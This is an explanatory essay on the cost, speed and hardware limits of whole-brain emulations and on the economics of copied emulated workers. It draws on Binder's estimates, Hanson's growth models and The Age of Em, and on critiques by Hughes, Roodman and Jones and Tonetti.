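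More chips would raise the maximum speed. With 200,000 chips, each would simulate a tenth as many neurons and finish updating them in about 1.1 microseconds. At 40 times human speed, a step lasts 2.5 microseconds, so on Binder's reasoning there might just be time for the messages. A subjective hour would then cost about $10,000, close to its price on the smaller machine at 5 times human speed. Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed holds fairly well in this range. It fails at around 100 times human speed, because messages between machines then take about as long as a whole step, as they would for the cortical microcircuit, and adding chips no longer helps.

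### What an hour costs

Binder assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. A subjective hour costs $8,000 if the emulation runs at 5 times human speed, and $40,000 if it runs at human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as the person it copies. Because of uncertainty about memory alone, the hourly rental cost could be anywhere from $20,000 to $80,000.

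These costs depart from Hanson's rule at low speeds. The owner has to rent all 20,000 chips for their memory, so the emulation costs the same per hour at any speed up to the ceiling.

The supply of chips also limits the number of copies. Binder uses the AI 2027 forecast's estimate that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Those chips could run 2,000 emulations if they were used for nothing else. Hanson's publicity for his book describes "an army of workers" made by copying one emulation a million times, which would take 500 times that many chips.

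Copying spreads the cost of the scan over many emulations. Binder estimates that scanning a human brain would cost around $4 billion, using improved versions of a method that swells the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. Running one emulation would take 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, to cost as much. Running a hundred copies would take six weeks. For any large workforce, the price of computing therefore matters far more than the price of the scan.

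### Why the estimates differ so much

Binder assumes general-purpose processors that each serve millions of neurons in turn, while Hanson expects specialised hardware that is far more parallel. In the extreme case, every neuron would have its own circuit. A neuron's reaction time of 20 milliseconds spans 200 of Binder's steps, so Hanson's 10,000 cycles allow 50 cycles per step. A circuit that did seven operations at once could finish Binder's 345 operations in those 50 cycles. Such a machine is conceivable, but it would need 86 billion of these circuits, each with its own memory close by.

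The level of detail in the neuron model matters almost as much. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest spiking neurons take 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Binder's neurons take about 3,450. With simple neurons, the 11 microseconds of computing per step would fall to less than 0.2 microseconds, and the network would become the main limit on speed. The number of chips would hardly change, though, because synapses take up nearly all the memory.

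An emulation could become prohibitively expensive if it needed more detail than Binder assumes. The memo mentions a simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one supercomputer node. No foreseeable machine could simulate a whole brain at this level of detail.

Matching the human brain's performance at tasks might take less computing than emulating a brain. In a 2020 report for Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. The lower figure is hundreds of times below Binder's reduced requirement, but it applies only to task performance. A program could do a lawyer's work with that much computing without emulating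 any particular lawyer.

Binder considers training a smaller network to imitate a finished emulation, which would save some computation. The network could probably capture how the person would respond over the next few seconds, but Binder is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs and memories develop over months or years. A network trained only on the emulation's behaviour would also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

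Distance explains another part of the gap. Hanson's comparison of signal speeds assumes a machine the size of a brain, but 20,000 chips fill a large building. At half the speed of light, a signal takes about two-thirds of a microsecond to travel 100 metres, excluding switching delays, but at a million times human speed each step of the emulation lasts a ten-thousandth of a microsecond.

On the other hand, Binder may be too strict in requiring all the chips to wait for one another at every step. In the fly model described earlier, a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds, or 18 steps, to affect the next neuron. If long-distance signals in the human model have similar delays, chips could send their spikes in batches and wait less often. This would ease the limit set by the network, but not the one set by the 11 microseconds of computing.

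Specialised hardware could help most with memory. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. Neuromorphic chips move less data because they store each synapse's data beside the circuits that use it. The analogue wafer goes further by making each synapse a physical circuit, but it holds only 2.4 million synapses, so a human brain would need about 70 million wafers.

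Binder's ceiling therefore applies to only one kind of machine, and engineers could probably exceed it with enough money. A few dozen times human speed seems conceivable on ordinary chips if data can move to and from memory fast enough. A factor of 1,000, which many of the economic scenarios use, would need compact, specialised hardware that nobody has designed at this scale. Hanson's factor of a million is better treated as a physical limit than as a forecast.

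### Why very slow emulations stop getting cheaper

An owner might want to run an emulation slowly to save money. The savings run out because a slow mind takes up as much memory as a fast one. If s is the speed factor, K is the hourly cost of computing at human speed and M is the hourly cost of holding the mind in memory, the total hourly cost is

M + K × s

Halving the speed halves only the second term, K × s. Once that term has fallen to about the size of M, slowing down further saves little, and soon almost nothing.

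While finishing his book, Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts for figures on the brain's memory and computing so that he could estimate how fast the slowest emulations would run. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports his answer as between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that speed, an emulation that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Hanson assumed that the prices of computing and memory would keep roughly their present ratio, as they had in the past.

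Binder's figures imply a much higher floor. On H100s, memory requirements already determine the cost at human speed, so slowing the emulation down saves nothing unless the mind moves to cheaper storage between bursts of activity. The memo prices ordinary cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month, so storing two petabytes costs $40,000 a month, as much as running the emulation for one hour. Storage would therefore be half the cost of an emulation that ran for one hour a month, or about 1/700 of human speed on average. Cheaper archives would lower the floor, but they would have to be millions of times cheaper to reach Hanson's middle estimate.

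Storage at this price also makes frequent backups expensive. If Hanson's saved states, taken every five minutes, were full copies, an hour of life would add twelve files, each costing $40,000 a month to store. The owner would have to store only what had changed since the last copy, or delete old copies quickly.

### Delay and distance

The faster an emulation runs, the slower the outside world seems to it. A delay of 0.1 seconds, which people barely notice on a phone call, feels like 100 seconds to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. If an ordinary person pauses for two seconds before answering, the emulation waits for what feels like more than half an hour. In practice, the emulation has to slow down for the two to have a natural conversation.

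Hanson reckons that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time. Suppose the reaction time is 0.1 subjective seconds. At speed factor N this lasts 0.1/N seconds on the clock, and in that time light has to go to the other emulation and come back. The greatest distance between them is therefore

300,000 km per second × 0.1/(2N) seconds = 15,000/N km

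At a factor of 1,000, the limit is 15 kilometres, the figure Hanson gives. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the practical limit is closer to 10 kilometres. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and adds the height of a body that could keep up with the mind.

| Speed factor | Time for one 0.1 ms step | How a 0.1-second delay feels | Greatest distance for conversation | Height of matching body |
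|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1.8 m |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 0.5 seconds | 3,000 km | 36 cm |
| 260 | 0.4 microseconds | 26 seconds | 58 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 100 seconds | 15 km | 1.8 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 microseconds | 28 hours | 15 m | 0.002 mm |

At Binder's ceiling, emulations could still talk across a continent. At Hanson's, they would have to share a building.

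In his 1994 article, Hanson noted that delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast uploads and make space seem more forbidding to settle. Computers would also seem slower, and so be less useful to them.

Travelling as data would also be slow if the data are as large as Binder thinks. Sending two petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 44 hours. The traveller would notice nothing, but colleagues running at 1,000 times human speed would wait five subjective years.

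### Bodies for fast minds

A fast mind would find an ordinary body frustratingly slow. Hanson observes in *Fast Em Bosses* that human reaction times roughly match the fraction of a second a hand or foot naturally takes to swing. Smaller limbs swing faster, so he proposes shrinking bodies in proportion to the speed of the mind.

"If Uploads Come First" (Hanson, 1994) describes a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall that moves and thinks 260 times as fast as a person. Its brain fits inside the head and uses about 16 watts, enough to make such a small body glow in air, so uploads of this size might prefer to live underwater to keep cool. Larger, slower bodies could stay cooler by using reversible computers, which save energy by not erasing information.

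Gravity would seem much weaker to these uploads. A body 7 millimetres tall would fall its own height in about 0.04 seconds, which the upload would experience as nearly ten seconds. Their voices would have to be very high-pitched, and their tiny eyes would see less detail in ordinary light.

The example depends on generous assumptions. Hanson supposed that running a brain model at human speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build computers from molecule-sized moving parts. Nobody has built such a computer. Binder's central case needs about 16 times as much memory, and hundreds of times as many operations per second even after all the savings. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them might use 14 megawatts.

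With hardware similar to today's, the brain would have to stay in a data centre and control its body by radio, an arrangement that Hanson also considered. The signal delay would limit how far the body could be from the brain. If the emulation ran at 260 times human speed, a body more than about 58 kilometres away would respond too slowly to feel like its own.

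## Economic theory of copied workers, wages and growth

Binder estimates that running an emulation on present AI chips would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per subjective hour, so emulating a lawyer who charges $200 an hour would lose money. The economic theory applies once hardware is cheap enough for a copy to earn more than it costs to run. Hanson developed most of this theory. Other economists have since modelled automation in general, and many of them expect much slower growth than he does.

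### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who hears from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether it could earn enough as a lawyer for some minimum standard of living.

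The copy needs no savings if it can expect to earn more than its minimum, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and still have a life worth living while it repays the debt. The lender could be the original lawyer or a stranger, and might take a share of the copy's income instead of fixed repayments.

Each copy adds to the supply of legal work and so lowers the wage. Copying a capable emulation is worthwhile as long as the wage is above the minimum it would accept, so copying continues until the wage is close to the lowest that any capable emulation will accept.

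Suppose a year of contract legal work pays $100,000, and an emulated lawyer's hardware, energy and upkeep cost $20,000 a year. Ann, a lawyer, would agree to be copied if the copy had at least $10,000 a year left to spend on itself, while Ben, another lawyer, would agree if his had $2,000. Investors finance copies of both until the wage falls to $30,000. Below that, Ann refuses, but investors keep copying Ben until the wage reaches $22,000. By then there are far more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are copies of Ben, and many of the human ones have lost their jobs.

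Hanson measures these wages per piece of work, not per hour. An emulation running at ten times human speed might earn ten times as much per hour of clock time, but its hardware would also cost about ten times as much.

If no emulation has the right training, investors can lend one the money to learn the trade and then copy it. They would recover the cost as software companies do, by charging more than an extra copy costs to run. Human workers would keep some advantages at first. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A million copies of one person might also have too few different ideas for creative work.

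Wages stop falling at one of two limits. At the first, which Hanson calls a limit of values, no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making for such low pay. At the second, subsistence, a lower wage would not cover the hardware, energy and upkeep an emulation needs to stay productive. He expected selection among copies to push wages from the limit of values towards subsistence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes a subsistence wage, too low for any human to live on, that covers rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power, occasional spare parts and a network connection.

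### What the argument needs

Wages would fall this far only if anyone is free to finance a copy, lenders can count on repayment, and emulations do not agree to limit their numbers.

If a government rationed licences for copies, wages would stay above the minimum, and much of the difference would probably go to whoever held the licences. Expensive scanning could have a similar effect for a while. At Binder's figure of $4 billion a scan, few firms would pay for one, and the first good emulation in each trade would have little competition.

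If loans were unenforceable, only emulations with savings could pay for copies, and wages would fall more slowly. Investors might then insist on owning emulations outright. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson considers several legal positions for cheap machine workers, from slaves to free minds whose creditors can repossess them. He concludes that the effect on wages hardly depends on which is most common, though it would matter enormously to the emulations. In his 1994 article, he suggests that lenders could make loans safer without ownership by lending to a copy family as a whole, or by refusing loans to any member of a family in which a copy has deliberately defaulted.

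Emulations might find it easier than human workers to agree to limit their numbers, because one family of copies could supply a whole trade. Hanson expects some families to decide centrally how many copies to make to keep prices up. But if a family charged too much, investors would have a reason to train a rival, so its prices could stay above subsistence by little more than the cost of that training.

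### Workers as a form of capital

A standard growth model shows why copying workers could matter so much for output. Let Y be output, K ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, L the number of workers and A the level of technology:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

With human workers, L grows slowly. If α is 1/3, doubling the buildings and machines raises output by only 26%, because each worker already has plenty of equipment. Now suppose that firms can buy workers as hardware at a price c each. Total capital W is then K + cL. Firms get the most output by putting a fraction α of it into ordinary capital and the rest into workers, which gives

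Y = B·W,  B = A·α^α·(1−α)^(1−α)·c^−(1−α)

Output is now proportional to capital, because the workforce can grow as fast as the equipment. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

g = s·B − δ

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose α is 1/3, the saving rate is 30%, depreciation is 5% a year and yearly output is a third of capital. The economy then grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. If c falls a hundredfold, B rises by a factor of 100^(2/3), or about 21.5, and output doubles in about 4 months.

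The wage in this model is B·c, just enough to cover the going return on a worker's hardware. Accumulating capital doesn't raise wages here as it does in an ordinary economy, because extra capital buys extra workers. The hundredfold fall in c also cuts the wage by a factor of about 4.6, while the yearly return on capital, before subtracting wear, rises from 33% to more than 700%.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a more cautious model, which covers any machine able to do human work. It assumes diminishing returns even when all kinds of capital and labour grow together. Human labour has a weight of 25% in production, computers 2% and other capital 50%. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While people do the work, growth is

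(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year

Once machines can replace them, labour's weight moves to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, and the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year. In a second version, computers take over jobs gradually. On one set of assumptions, their share of job types rises from 25% to 75% in four years.

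Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the assumed fall in computer prices. The formula for the machine economy would give annual growth of 4.3%, the same rate as before, if prices stopped falling, and about 21% if they halved every five years. Hanson also assumes that new capital is ready for use instantly and never wears out. When he lets technology improve with experience, the results become very sensitive to the weight of human labour. Reducing that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate.

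### Growth rates in history

Hanson bases his most dramatic forecasts on economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years, treating history as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. One fit adds the eras together. His preferred fit also allows a new era to replace the old one or build on it.

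| Era | Doubling time when the eras are added | Doubling time in the preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | No separate era |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The estimate for the next era is based on the assumption that growth will speed up by about as much as it did in earlier transitions. The preferred fit has only three such transitions, and the speedup in the earliest comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human economy. The data are also thin. Hanson relies on two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

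The preferred fit also matches recent history poorly. It implies that world output should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2020, with the doubling time falling toward 6.3 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. The IEEE Spectrum article starts from a 15-year doubling time, speeds it up by a factor of 60 to 250 and gives the result as a week to a month, but those figures give three weeks to three months.

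Roodman reads the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Taken literally, this would make output infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thinks output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if the economy destroys something it depends on. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially. If so, its growth rate tends to fall.

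History therefore shows that growth rates can change greatly, but it is weak evidence for any particular doubling time and doesn't show that emulations would cause the next change. The IEEE Spectrum article gives reasons they might. Factories could produce workers much faster than people can raise and educate them, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and wider use would make computers improve faster still. But Hanson's own growth model, which includes the falling price of computing, gives a doubling time of 18 months, not weeks. Even in the simple model, after the hundredfold fall in c, output would take five weeks to double if people saved everything they produced.

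### Who gains

Wages need not fall at first. The IEEE Spectrum article compares machine abilities to a rising sea and human tasks to land. While machines can do only the lowest tasks, the people who do the others become more valuable, because machines do the rest of the work cheaply. But emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so a small further improvement would let them take over nearly all of those tasks at once, as a slightly higher sea would flood a wide plateau.

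In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) expects human wages to fall to the cost of the competing machines, leaving people to live on shares, land and other property. In the simple model, the owners of capital receive almost all income, including what the emulations earn to pay for their hardware. If a fund keeps pace with an economy that doubles every 18 months, $10,000 becomes about $10 million in 15 years if the owner spends none of it, but people without property gain nothing from these returns.

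Hanson argued in 1994 that nearly everyone could still be better off, because total wealth would rise. People would need to own a mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations. He proposed letting workers sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. They would have to sell early, because investors who expected wages to collapse would pay little for a claim on them. He also recognised that many people would fail to prepare and would later ask politicians to put things right.

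Human workers would do much better if customers still wanted some services from real people. In a variation of Hanson's growth model where human labour keeps a weight of 5%, wages fall to a fifth of their former level relative to output, but then grow with the economy and would recover in under six years. The economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages would vary widely around the average, since people who could do such jobs might become rich while others earned almost nothing.

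Each copy of a popular emulated worker might be poor even if its family of copies held great wealth as a whole. Hanson compares the original who founds such a family to parents who prefer the cost of children to a richer life without them. But the copies have to live on low wages, and an agreement that seemed reasonable before copying may seem less so to the copy who has to work off the loan.

### Taxing emulations or banning them

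Hanson expected voters to demand a ban on emulations and argued for a tax instead. Without a world government, a ban would probably only delay emulations until some other country allowed them. By then computers would be cheaper, so the first emulations could multiply and gain experience even faster before rivals appeared. He thought this delay would make the transition more sudden and unequal. A tax would let the economy grow and would raise money for people who lost their wages.

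In a footnote he adds that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. But an emulation already at subsistence has no spare income. If the tax left it unable to cover its costs, investors would finance fewer copies until wages rose enough to cover the tax. The cost of the tax would then fall on buyers of the work and owners of scarce resources such as land, and some emulations would never exist.

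In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two debated it by email in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Although Hughes owned mutual funds, he didn't trust a political system run by unaccountable elites to share the gains. He favoured a basic income for everyone, limits on copying, a maximum working week and a law reserving at least 30% of an emulation's computing time for its own pursuits. Hanson replied that economists usually study a lightly regulated case first, and that studying it doesn't mean recommending it.

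Hanson also asked who would count as poor. Humans would have higher incomes than emulations but would need far more to live on, and a family of poor copies might be rich if counted as one person. Hughes wanted to redistribute money from rich to poor in any case, but conceded that the question about families was serious. He suggested that a legislature might need one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

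Hanson and Hughes disagreed about the ethics of copying as much as the economics. Hanson argued that wages could stay far above the cost of making an emulation only if the law prevented most emulations from existing. He counted that as a loss because he thought it good to create lives worth living. Hughes accepted that regulation would reduce the number of emulations, but he saw no objection to limiting copies because he held that people who might exist have no rights.

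They also discussed whether such a law would work. Suppose an emulation costs $1 a year to run, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and an emulated businessman needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally costs $1 million a year. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself costs $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an emulation. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes thought that cheaper surveillance might make enforcement affordable. They agreed that enforcement would require global governance.

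How easily people could break the law depends on the hardware. By Binder's figures, an emulation would fill a large building and cost about $350 million a year, so inspectors could easily find it. A government would have its best chance of setting up limits or taxes while emulations were still expensive.

### Bottlenecks

Economists disagree about growth partly because they model machines in different ways. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey models that add AI to a standard production function, models that divide the economy into tasks, and models in which AI also helps improve technology.

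The recent case for slow growth comes from task models. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

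(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would add about 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add 19% by this formula, though their draft gives 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a related article by Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at around 2% a year.

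Much of Hanson's disagreement with these economists is about the value of σ. His growth model in effect sets it at 1, so more machines can always make up for a shortage of human services. That is why leaving 5% of the work to humans slows his economy only slightly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 5% of tasks stay human forever and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold. Growth then settles at 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at the remaining tasks.

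In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their present trend if automation continues as it has in American business generally. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These results depend on the past rate of automation, which the two measured by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, machines in private business may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers, instead of at least 3.6.

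Critics mostly question how long the weak links would last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies weak links as the main reason the two groups' forecasts differ. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

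Emulations would remove more weak links than most technologies. Hanson argues in the IEEE Spectrum article that no improvement in one small sector could transform growth, but that human labour is different because every sector uses it. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including calming a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and teaching a kindergarten class. An emulation of a good nurse, electrician or teacher could do these if it had a capable enough body. Without one, it could do only desk work, and the 19% estimate for cognitive work would be a better guide. If emulations had bodies for every kind of job, the economy would come close to one in which machines do everything, a case where Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth.

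Their model does not include land or energy, which would still be scarce. On today's chips, each emulation would need about 14 megawatts, so a million would use about four times as much electricity as the world now generates. Hardware would have to become far more efficient before emulations could replace much of the workforce, and after that the power supply would still have to grow almost as fast as the number of emulations.

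The time needed to build factories would also limit growth. In the simple model, an economy that doubles every four months produces goods worth its entire capital stock every seven weeks. Power stations and chip factories take years to build. If all new capital took one year to come into use, output would double in about ten months instead of four, and with a two-year delay it would take fourteen months. Faster minds could shorten planning, but they would not make concrete set or crops grow faster. Hanson noted that when most physical processes run at human speed, paying for much faster minds may not be worthwhile.

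The effect of scarce land depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If land receives a tenth of all income and σ is 1, capital would at first double every four months after the hundredfold fall in the price of workers. Once capital had grown a thousandfold, it would still double about every eight months, so it would be a long time before scarce land slowed the boom much. If σ were 0.3, rents would take a growing share of income and output would eventually reach a ceiling. Hanson's tiny bodies, or emulations with no bodies at all, would need very little space, but their power stations and mines would need much more.

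## Social-science projections of the jobs and speeds of emulated workers

Growth models treat emulated workers as a quantity of labour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson tries to describe their working lives, including whom employers would copy, how fast each kind of worker would run, how long a copy would last and how much it would swear.

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap while other AI is still well short of human level, then works out what standard results in physics, economics and sociology imply for each topic. In an interview with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compares this to economic history, where scholars also describe whole societies from thin evidence and fill the gaps with theory. But Hanson has only his assumptions to start from, without the documents and ruins available to historians.

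To simplify the analysis, Hanson assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, that the upheaval of the first years is over, and that engineers can copy minds or change their speed but can hardly alter them otherwise. Where no theory applies, he expects present habits to continue. For example, people swear now for reasons nobody fully understands, so emulations probably will too.

In a typical passage, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in his review on Slate Star Codex, Hanson starts from studies of tired workers, whose mental performance drops by about 0.1% a minute and recovers by about 1% a minute when they rest. They should therefore rest for about a tenth of the day, with a break every hour or two. From these measurements of real people, Hanson draws his own inference that employers will design many tasks to take about an hour, and that many short-lived copies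 will last about that long.

Hanson puts the chance that the whole picture in *The Age of Em* is right at less than one in a thousand. If his main assumptions hold, he expects the book to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations. He told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a conclusion, so readers can reject most of them without affecting the rest. This is true of his prediction about swearing but much less true of the speed of a typical worker and the growth rate of the economy, because his accounts of careers, cities and the length of the era all depend on those two numbers.

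### A thousand families

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy families, because employers who can copy anyone will copy the best worker they can find. In his 2012 talk, he guessed about 300 families. In a population of a trillion emulations, 1,000 families would average a billion members each. The people they were copied from would be about one in seven million of those alive in 2012. Everyone would know the common types, so an emulation meeting a particular George for the first time would already know George's character, history and tastes.

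The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, in occupations with many customers, such as software engineering and law. Employers would soon prefer younger people, who adapt more easily to an unfamiliar world. Scanning destroys the brain, and Hanson acknowledges that companies might ask parents for permission to scan promising children.

Training would be cheap because one copy can learn a trade for all the others. Suppose a firm trains 100 candidates for ten subjective years each and makes a million copies of the best one. The training amounts to less than nine hours of running time per copy. Hanson therefore expects firms to want a wide variety of trainees but very similar workers. Most workers would be near their most productive age, perhaps 50 or older. He expects that within a few subjective centuries minds would become too inflexible to compete, but this is a guess,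 since nobody has lived that long.

Hanson expects most workers to run at about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. He assumes that the economy doubles every month, and jobs change with it. At 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, long enough for a whole career in one trade. At 100 times, it lasts about eight, so workers would have to keep retraining. But workers much faster than 1,000 times human speed could not meet comfortably across a city, and would have to pay for hardware near its centre.

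The argument requires a much lower speed if growth is slower. With the 18-month doubling time of Hanson's own growth model, a speed factor of about 55 would be enough to fit 83 subjective years into one doubling. That speed is much closer to what ordinary chips might achieve.

About 80% of the work would take place in virtual offices, and the rest would need physical bodies. Most emulations would live in a few very dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the space. Firms would copy whole teams so that friends and lovers could stay together, and would usually avoid putting two copies of the same person on one team.

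### Copies that last an hour

Short-lived copies do most of the work in Hanson's scenario. A worker who puts in 12 hours a day still needs hardware for the other 12, while a copy made for one task can work for nearly all of its existence. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who is saved as a file after a good night's sleep. Whenever the working copy gets tired, it finishes the operation and the hospital starts a fresh copy, so one night's sleep is enough for any number of operations.

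In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who splits into 1,000 copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the remaining copy has the rest of the day off. The plumber remembers a life of two-hour working days, although about 99% of the hours the copies live through are spent working. A software developer could also write a large program by designing the main modules, making a copy to write each one, and letting those copies split again for the smaller parts. As the parts are finished and tested, copies end until only one is left to test the whole program.

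This saves money only if the experience is not worth keeping, because emulations cannot merge their memories in this scenario. The plumber forgets 999 of the day's 1,000 jobs, including anything learned about those customers' pipes. In a comment on Econlib, Hanson accepts that workers in many jobs learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers, which is a reason to keep those workers running.

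Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting part of a day, not as death. Copies could also retire instead of ending. A retired copy might run at a thousandth of its former speed, which would cost very little and make history seem to pass quickly. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100, so a year at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, which $10 in savings would cover at 1% interest. The retiree would experience a week every twenty years. Storage costs would reduce the savings, and at Binder's prices, running a human-speed emulation a thousand times slower would cut its costs only about 420-fold. War is the greater danger, and Alexander thinks it would probably destroy the hardware after what feels to the retiree like a couple of minutes. Even if the hardware survived Hanson's whole era, which lasts a year or two by the calendar, the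 retiree would experience less than a day of it.

### Fast and slow jobs

| Activity | Speed | Hanson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling small machines | Fast | Small parts move quickly, so the operator must react quickly |
| Management | Fast | One mind can coordinate more people |
| Software races | As fast as possible | The first team to finish wins |
| Leisure | Faster than work | The worker is back sooner |
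| Steering a supertanker | Slow | The ship responds slowly |
| Dealing with humans | About human speed | The two have to hold a conversation |
| Retirement | Very slow | It is cheap |

The best speed for an emulated worker in a physical job depends on the machine it operates. If a supertanker takes ten minutes to turn, a pilot running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the turn as lasting about a week. A slower pilot would steer just as well and cost less.

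Hanson's example for managers is a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four direct subordinates. The top three levels contain 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. A single manager running 21 times as fast as the staff could replace them all for about the same hardware cost, and would eliminate disagreements among them. This manager would have 64 direct subordinates and could give each about 20 minutes in every hour they work, before allowing for sleep. But the manager would also age 21 times as fast and so have to retire much earlier by the calendar.

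Software races would probably be slower than Hanson suggests when he says in the talk that one would be "over in an instant". A programmer running at a million times human speed would live through a year in 32 seconds, but the programs being tested would not run any faster. A test that takes one second on an ordinary computer would keep the programmer waiting for more than eleven subjective days.

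These differences would produce a class system. Fast emulations would tend to be older, richer and in charge, and they would usually win arguments. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below, because emulations want to match the speed of the people they deal with. Differences in speed would also make culture harder to share. By the time a visitor to a fast community had brought a new kind of music back to slower friends and they had tried it, the fast community would have moved on to something else.

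### One firm's working day

A hypothetical firm that designs control software for pumps has 48 engineers who run at 1,000 times human speed, a manager who runs at 8,000 times human speed, and a sales agent who talks to human customers. The engineers' 12-hour working day lasts 43 seconds of clock time.

Early in the day, one of the engineers needs an hour with the manager. At her usual speed, the manager would hear her words stretched eightfold, and the meeting would take eight of the manager's hours. She therefore raises her speed to the manager's 8,000, so the meeting takes only seven and a half minutes for her colleagues. Her hardware has to be within two kilometres of the manager's during the meeting to avoid a noticeable signal delay. The manager experiences four days during the engineers' shift and can give each engineer an hour by working half of that time.

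Later, one team has 12 hours of work left on its part of the program and another has 18. The second team speeds up by half so that both finish together. Everyone on that team has to speed up at the same time, or they could no longer talk normally to one another. The team's hardware costs more per hour but runs for fewer hours, so the total cost stays about the same.

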